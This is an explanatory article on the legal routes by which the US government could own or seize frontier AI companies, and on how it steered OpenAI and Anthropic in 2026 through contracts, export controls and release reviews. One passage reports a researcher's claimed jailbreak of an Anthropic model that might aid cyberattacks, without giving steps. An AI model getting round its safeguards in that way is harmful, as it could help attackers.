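By early December, six months after Trump said he would look into it, the government had no known stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX or Google, and Trump had issued no known order to acquire one. Under the executive order that CoinGape reports from the September event, federal agencies were to call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Congress had not created a public fund to hold AI shares. Sanders's bill was unlikely from the start to pass a closely divided Congress, and some Republicans disliked government shareholding no matter who proposed it. Senator Ted Cruz said in June that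 the government should not be "an equity holder in private companies", as Mitchell reports, and Senator Josh Hawley said that he was "not a huge fan" of government owning industry.

Trump seems to like the idea of the government owning shares in an AI company, but the lack of action suggests he hasn't made it a priority. His administration has taken stakes in many other companies. If he had badly wanted one in an AI company, he could at least have publicly accepted the 5 percent that OpenAI was reportedly offering and asked Congress for any authority he lacked. Instead, when asked about the offer, he talked about Intel. Private talks could still have gone further than anyone has reported.

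It would also be harder now for SpaceX and Anthropic to give the government shares than when Altman first made his pitch. Both companies were private then, and a fairly small group of founders and investors could have agreed to it. Both have since sold shares to the public, and issuing new shares to the government for nothing would reduce the value of everyone else's. OpenAI is still private and has already discussed a figure, so it is the most likely to be first if Trump does take a stake in a frontier AI company.

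## What US law lets a president take

No current law lets a president take ownership of an AI company on his own authority. Existing statutes let him put government orders ahead of other customers', occupy a plant whose owner refuses military work, and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. If a company's shareholders did not want to sell, he would need an act of Congress to take ownership and the money to pay them.

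| Route | What the government could get | Who must agree | Where it is weakest in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority service, perhaps on the government's terms | The president alone | Demands for something the company does not already sell |
| Plant-seizure statutes | Temporary possession of a plant, for rent | The president, with notice to Congress for some large orders | Whether an AI model is the kind of product these laws cover |
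| The president's own constitutional power | Possession, if the courts allowed it | The president alone | Nearly everywhere, since a 1952 ruling |
| Emergency economic powers | A freeze on property with a foreign interest | The president, after he declares an emergency | American ownership of the company |
| A new act of Congress | Full ownership | Congress and the president | The price |
| Shares in return for money or permission | Usually a minority stake | The company and a federal agency | The agency's authority to ask for shares |

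### The Defense Production Act, part by part

The Defense Production Act, the law people most often mention as a way to nationalize AI, no longer lets the president requisition private property. When Congress passed the act in 1950, it had seven parts, and Title II granted that power. Congress let the power lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for members of Congress. Only Titles I, III and VII remain.

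Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president power to compel companies. Agencies routinely use one part of it, priority orders, to move government work to the front of a supplier's queue. An AI company that received such an order would have to serve the Pentagon before other customers when computing capacity is short. The act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts employment contracts. A president could therefore make OpenAI fill an order, but could not use the act to make a researcher stay there and work on it.

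The other part of Title I lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense and require companies to accept contracts. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and how Trump and Biden both used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Otherwise presidents have barely used this power since the 1950s, so judges have had few chances to rule on its limits. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing real hardship. Advanced chips would fit that description better than an AI model, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

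Title III lets the government offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, but presidents regularly waive this requirement, as Trump did for several energy programs in April 2026. A company can turn the money down, so Title III is of little use against an unwilling one.

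Title VII lets the government gather information. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under it requiring AI companies to report on their training runs, their safety test results, who held their model weights, and how they protected those weights. Trump rescinded that order, though he or a later president could issue a similar one. The government would then learn a good deal about what the companies were building, but would gain no power to decide what they build.

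On December 5, 2026, the act was in force and due to expire on December 11. A provision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) had moved the expiry date from September 30. Trump signed the law containing that provision on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Government funding was also due to run out on December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another temporary extension among the likely outcomes for the laws expiring that day.

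Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses of the Defense Production Act in the past 40 years, including one in October and November 2025. During that lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably still place orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but the power to compel companies does.

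On April 15, 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The new limit might not restrain a president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself. About eleven days after the vote, The Atlantic reported renewed talk of using the act on AI companies.

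### Could it reach the weights, or the training?

No court has decided whether the act lets the government dictate how an AI company supplies or trains its models. The Pentagon's February threat against Anthropic might have led to a ruling, but the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, according to Lawfare.

Much of the dispute is about whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some federal agencies think the act lets them require companies to accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to write that power into the law clearly, and it did not. The act's regulations partly support him, since a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the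 Commerce Department directs otherwise.

The government might want Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain military uses. It could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. The allocation power lets the president act "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, since it sells no version without them. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

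The government's case is weaker if it wants Anthropic to retrain the model, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts are wary of officials who find vast powers in vague laws. A federal magistrate judge in New York also refused in 2016 to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though that case is only a partial guide because it involved the All Writs Act, an older and much vaguer law.

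A company could also invoke the First Amendment. If choosing how a model responds is editorial judgment, an order to stop the model from objecting to mass surveillance would force the company to express views it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends to algorithms. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, call the attempt to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

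A demand for a copy of the weights probably falls between these two. The file already exists, so the company would not have to build anything, which helps the government's case. But the leading labs sell access to their best models and keep the files to themselves, so they could argue that they do not supply the item. The act's definition of "materials" includes technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of another product, and the weights are the product itself. The information-gathering power looks no more promising, since officials can learn what they need for oversight without keeping a working copy of the model.

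The company would also have a claim for payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and the weights of a leading model are probably among the most valuable trade secrets. The company would keep its original, so its loss would depend on what the government did with the copy. It would lose one customer's business if the Pentagon kept the copy for its own use, but could lose most of its advantage over competitors if the copy leaked.

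Officials may not need to win any of these arguments. A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so Bullock expects it to comply under protest and ask a court to halt the order immediately. Rozenshtein thinks a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior. If a company gives in without going to court, no judge rules on whether the government had the authority, and the next company faces the same uncertainty.

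### The steel mills

The leading case on presidential seizure began with a wage dispute during the Korean War. A federal board recommended a raise for steelworkers, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them increase prices beyond its price controls. The union called a strike for April 9, 1952. The evening before, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea.

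Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills, now as managers for the United States. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and invited it to act, but Congress neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. The companies sued, and a federal judge ruled for them at the end of the month. On June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

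Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, then still in force, whose procedure the government's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. When Congress rewrote labor law in 1947, it had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

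Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus all that Congress can give him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
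3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them. The government had cited Jackson's own words from 1941, when, as attorney general, he defended President Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of a strikebound aircraft factory.

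### Seizing an AI company without Congress

A president who seized OpenAI would be on the strongest legal ground if a statute authorized the seizure, which would put it in Jackson's first category. Two old statutes still let a president take possession of a plant.

The broader of the two descends from one of the laws that Truman did not use. It dates from 1948, is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and does not require a war. The president places an order for goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If the order is for more than $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, during which either chamber can pass a resolution to block it. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, the president may immediately take over "any plant, mine, or other facility" of that company and run it to produce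 the goods, but the government must pay the owner rent.

The other statute, in Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. It covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The owner again receives rent. Under either law, people who refuse to comply can go to prison for up to three years.

These laws are a poor fit for AI. The first covers "articles or materials", and a company could argue that a model running on a remote server is neither. A model that millions of people use is also hard to describe as bought exclusively for the armed forces, though a special military version might qualify. Even a successful seizure would reach only OpenAI's own facilities, because the companies that rent computing capacity to it would not have refused an order.

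The 60-day rule is also legally uncertain. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overrule the executive branch by itself, so a resolution blocking an order might have no legal force. A court would then have to decide whether the rest of the law would still be valid without that safeguard.

A president who ignored both statutes would probably fall into the third category, as Truman did. His lawyers would argue for the second, because no seizure law mentions AI. But Congress has set conditions for taking over plants in general, and it let the wider requisition power expire a year after *Youngstown*. It would be odd if a president could seize a software company without a statute when he can seize a munitions factory only after it refuses an order. Wartime seizures that relied on a statute had a much stronger legal basis. When the government took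 over the Ken-Rad radio tube plants in Kentucky in 1944, the president's order cited a specific section of the 1940 draft law, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944).

The president's best argument would be a true emergency. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman but wrote that a president has wide powers in a grave crisis when Congress has not laid down a procedure. The three dissenters would have let Truman hold the mills until Congress acted. If someone were using a model to shut down hospitals or power stations, a judge might well hesitate to order the government to give it up. That argument would support a brief occupation to stop the harm much better than it would support keeping the company.

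An early court order might also come too late. Truman could return the mills almost as he had found them, but officials who held an AI lab for a weekend could copy its models' weights. A judge could order them to delete the copies but would have trouble checking that they had.

### Emergency economic powers

Presidents impose most economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it.

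The act is poorly suited to taking over an American company. Blocking property freezes it without transferring it, so the owner keeps the title and the government gains no right to run the business. The president can confiscate property under the act only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the country, and only from foreigners who took part or helped.

The word "any" gives the government some room for a broad reading. A president could try to block dealings in the OpenAI stake held by SoftBank of Japan, or argue that the stake gives a foreigner an interest in OpenAI's own property. Courts have read the phrase broadly before. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the charity used its money to benefit people abroad. But the government suspected that charity of funding terrorism.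 Applying the same reasoning to every American company with a foreign shareholder would extend the president's power to nearly the whole stock market, and a court would probably refuse to do that.

The Supreme Court has recently been reluctant to read this act broadly. Rozenshtein notes that the Court struck down the core of the emergency tariffs Trump imposed under the act. A judge who doubts that the power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them is unlikely to find a power to nationalize companies in the same sentence of the act.

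The act could still seriously harm an AI company. A president might forbid the company to deal with certain foreign customers, investors or suppliers, and that prospect could make its managers more cooperative.

### What a full takeover would cost

If Congress passed a law to nationalize an AI company, most of these objections would disappear, and the main question would be how much the government had to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so a company would have little chance of blocking the takeover by arguing that it wasn't for public use. "Just compensation" normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking.

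OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in its November funding round. The administration's request for discretionary defense spending in fiscal 2027, which covers most of the Pentagon's ordinary budget, is $1.1 trillion, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Buying OpenAI alone at that price would cost about 14 percent more than the request. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be about $56 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. Congress would be paying for profits OpenAI might earn many years from now.

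A court could set a different figure, because the investors in that round bought less than 1 percent of the company, and the price of a small stake may not reflect the value of the whole. OpenAI's lawyers might ask for more, since buyers usually pay extra for control. Government lawyers would point out that revenue had fallen short of the company's own forecasts. The government could not lower the price by frightening investors first, because courts disregard changes in value caused by the expectation of the taking itself. It would also owe the value from the day before the takeover even if the researchers quit a week later.

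Delay can also be expensive. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in late February. By early December, its stock market value was more than four times that.

Temporary possession would cost less, but probably still a lot. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for several years. The government offered rent for the building and machinery, but the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that it also owed something for the customers the business had lost during that time. By that reasoning, a government that ran OpenAI for a year and served only the military would have to pay for the ordinary users who had moved to Claude or Gemini.

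Congress might not have to approve the payment in advance. When the government loses a claim in court, the money normally comes from a permanent appropriation called the Judgment Fund, which has no dollar limit. A president acting under a seizure statute could in theory take the property first and have the Treasury pay later. If the seizure had no legal basis, the owners would more likely ask a judge to undo it, as the steel companies did.

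### Shares in return for something

A government can ask a company for shares when the company needs something from it, even if it cannot afford to buy the company and has no power to seize it. The US government came to own most of the insurer American International Group (AIG) this way, and the lawsuit that followed is the closest precedent for a disputed stake in an AI company.

On September 16, 2008, the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered it an $85 billion loan, on the condition that the government receive 79.9 percent of the company. AIG's board accepted that night, since the alternative was bankruptcy. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011 for tens of billions of dollars.

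In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had broken the law by demanding ownership of AIG in return for an emergency loan. The Federal Reserve Act let the central bank charge interest on such loans, but Wheeler found nothing in it that let the bank demand ownership. AIG's board had consented under pressure, but its consent did not give the government a power that Congress had withheld. Wheeler still awarded Starr nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and its shares would have been worthless. In his view, the shareholders had lost nothing by keeping a fifth of the company.

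A federal appeals court threw out Starr's claim in 2017, holding that any injury from issuing the new shares was to AIG, so only AIG could sue over it. AIG's board had decided not to. The court did not decide whether the government had been allowed to take the stake, and Wheeler's ruling on that point no longer stands. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

If an AI company gave the government 5 percent of its shares, the same question of authority would arise, and the answer would depend on what the company received in return. In July 2025 the government used Title III of the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the relevant section does not explicitly authorize buying shares. The House committee's bill would allow such purchases only for stakes below 15 percent,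 and only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX could hardly meet the second condition after raising tens of billions of dollars from investors.

*Starr* suggests that a legally doubtful deal might survive. If OpenAI's board agreed to hand over shares, an unhappy investor would probably have no claim against the government, but could still sue the directors for giving away the company's property. OpenAI would have little reason to sue over a deal it had just made. If it did, it would be in a better position than AIG's shareholders were. It is not bankrupt, and 5 percent of it is worth about $62 billion, so a judge could not easily conclude that it had lost nothing.

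Taking shares in return for permission is legally riskier for the government than taking them in return for money. The Supreme Court has limited what officials can demand from people who need a permit, mostly in cases about land. Two of its rulings on other kinds of property could support different conclusions about AI. In *Monsanto*, the Court let the government require a pesticide maker to disclose trade secrets about its products' safety as a condition of selling them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop in return for the right to sell the rest, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides.

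The government would argue that a powerful model is more like a pesticide than a raisin, and it would have a good case for requiring safety tests. A company that wants to release a model capable of cyberattacks may have to show officials how the model behaves. The less a condition has to do with the risk, the more it resembles taking the raisin growers' crop. A demand for shares would be harder to defend, because owning 5 percent of OpenAI would not make its model any less dangerous.

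### Holding shares that a company gives away

Altman's reported idea of donated shares avoids most of these problems because the company would give them voluntarily. However, federal agencies need legal authority to accept gifts.

One such law lets the Treasury accept shares from anyone who wants to help reduce the national debt, but the donor must give them on the condition that the government sells them and spends the proceeds on the debt. If OpenAI gave the Treasury 5 percent of its shares under this law, the debt would shrink slightly, but the public would not keep a stake in the company.

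The Commerce Department has a broader power to accept and hold gifts that help with its own work. Officials might argue that a stake in OpenAI helps the department promote American industry. That argument would be weak, though perhaps nobody would challenge it. Income from the stake would still have to support the department's work, so it could not go to households as a dividend. When Congress has wanted officials to take gifts of property on a large scale, it has explicitly authorized them to do so. During the Second World War, for example, it let the military acquire land, and property on it, by "purchase, donation, or other means of transfer".

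A permanent public fund would almost certainly need a new law. A federal agency cannot set up a corporation to act for it without specific authorization from Congress, and the Constitution forbids paying money out of the Treasury without an appropriation. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Trump would need their votes to send Americans the dividends he has talked about. A company that wanted to share its profits sooner could put shares into a private trust for the public's benefit without an act of Congress, but the government would not own the shares.

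## How the government has steered AI companies without owning them

In 2026 the Trump administration influenced which customers AI companies served, on what terms, and when they released new models. It did this without owning a share in any of the leading developers.

| Episode | Instrument | Legal basis | What the company did | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, from February | Threat to use the Defense Production Act, then a "supply chain risk" label | Two procurement laws | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued | A court struck down one label; the other survived a first appeal |
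| Access to Mythos, April | Request | None | Anthropic disputed one of the White House's reasons | Anthropic had moved on to newer models |
| Review order, June 2 | Executive order | The president's authority over federal agencies | Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to early testing | Officials had finished a voluntary framework by August 1 |
| Export controls, June 12 | Letter requiring a license | Export law, read in a new way | Anthropic switched off two models for everyone | The government lifted the controls on June 30 |
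| GPT-5.6, June | Request | None | OpenAI limited the first release to about 20 partners | OpenAI released the model to the public in early July |

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally only go elsewhere, but on February 24 Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. He apparently dropped the threat within days.

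The administration then did nearly the opposite and stopped buying. On February 27 Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and Hegseth posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. The following Monday, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to government contractors in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man had cited a law. The label is also hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because the Defense Production Act is for supplies that the country needs, while the label is for products too risky to keep.

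The legal basis followed in letters dated March 3, which invoked two statutes. One, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that no American company had received such a label before.

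Anthropic had to sue twice because each statute has its own route to court, and the two cases had different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Title 10 label on March 26 and blocked Trump's instruction to the agencies. The government appealed a week later, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026). On August 27 Lin set the label aside, holding that a company enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith is not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She relied partly on the fact that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

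The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to pause the label, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

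That reasoning could apply to other AI companies too, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. Even so, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The Pentagon would still have to show that removing a product was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but courts usually defer to the military on such questions.

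In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Other federal agencies may use Claude.

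The label did not get Anthropic to drop either restriction, and the company's value more than quadrupled between late February and December. The dispute may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors. At the end of April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful governmental purpose", terms that OpenAI and xAI had accepted earlier in the year, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Google may simply have wanted the business, but its executives had also seen the government blacklist the one company that refused.

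### Who could use Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products, other officials were trying to get access to its newest one, Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos on April 7 and limited it to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that by early May the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. Some officials were working out how agencies could get around the government's ban.

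Anthropic planned to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120, and the White House objected. Officials feared the model would reach people who would misuse it. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more companies and the government at once, which Anthropic denied.

The second worry is an ordinary one for a large customer. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could have addressed it without stopping Anthropic from serving anyone else, but the White House made an informal request instead. Transformer notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no set threshold for when it would try. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it was already fighting the administration in two courts and had reason to avoid another dispute.

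### The postponed order and the signed one

On May 5, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models for testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and other national security risks. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

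Officials disagreed about how much further to go. Economic and technology advisers worried about delaying releases, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. In late May the White House invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation. The draft was nearly identical to the order Trump later signed, so his hesitation probably had more to do with reviewing models at all than with any particular clause.

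Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in stages:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that it is still building.
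3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. Some news accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House repeated this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to The Next Web, companies can decline to take part without penalty. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) agreed that the scheme was voluntary in form but called it the administration's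 first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that the White House summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a briefing before they had seen the framework's details, and would not say whether it would publish those details. A company that was not invited would have had to decide whether to volunteer for the process without seeing them.

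The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 was milder still. It called for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to oversee them, but it created no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation.

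### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic. A letter from Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

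A warning from Amazon led to the order. A researcher there believed they had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so it had little to gain from inventing the problem.

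It is much less clear whether the finding justified the response. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company. Lutnick did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said he gave the company no details of the security concern, so outsiders had no good way to settle the question.

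The legal basis was new as well. The law firm Mayer Brown examines it in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both were a stretch:

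- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no code changes hands. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to every foreigner, Canadians included.

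A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. No ruling on that argument is known, and the lawsuit may have become moot when the controls ended. Anthropic complied the same evening but objected publicly. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government retreated in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported this in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions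 of people, had been under the controls for 18 days.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

In the last week of June, the White House asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the request came from the national cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and that officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

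OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), so the central fact does not depend on anonymous sources. It said it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman's comments indicate that officials did more than receive a list of those partners. Quartz (2026) reports that he told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and puts the number of partners at 20. According to teiss, he also wrote on X that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

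No law required OpenAI to agree, and the June 2 order's framework was more than a month from completion. Fortune (2026) notes OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. According to Axios' source, the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the export controls did not start that cooperation, but they may have influenced how OpenAI answered the specific request. Fable had been unavailable for almost two weeks by then, and Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, spoke to Altman on June 24. He wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

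DW reported that the public got the model in early July, so the delay lasted at most about two weeks. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default". By early December it had also released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, whatever review they went through.

### The case for calling it soft nationalization

Transformer quotes Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, calling the April intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". He meant that Anthropic had come to need something like permission before it could sell, although no law required it. The later export controls and GPT-5.6 request fit his description better than the Mythos intervention did.

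The soft nationalization thesis goes further. It predicts that as AI models become more important to national security, the government will add controls one at a time, each in response to a particular worry, until it has most of the influence that ownership would bring. This process would not require any official to decide to nationalize anything.

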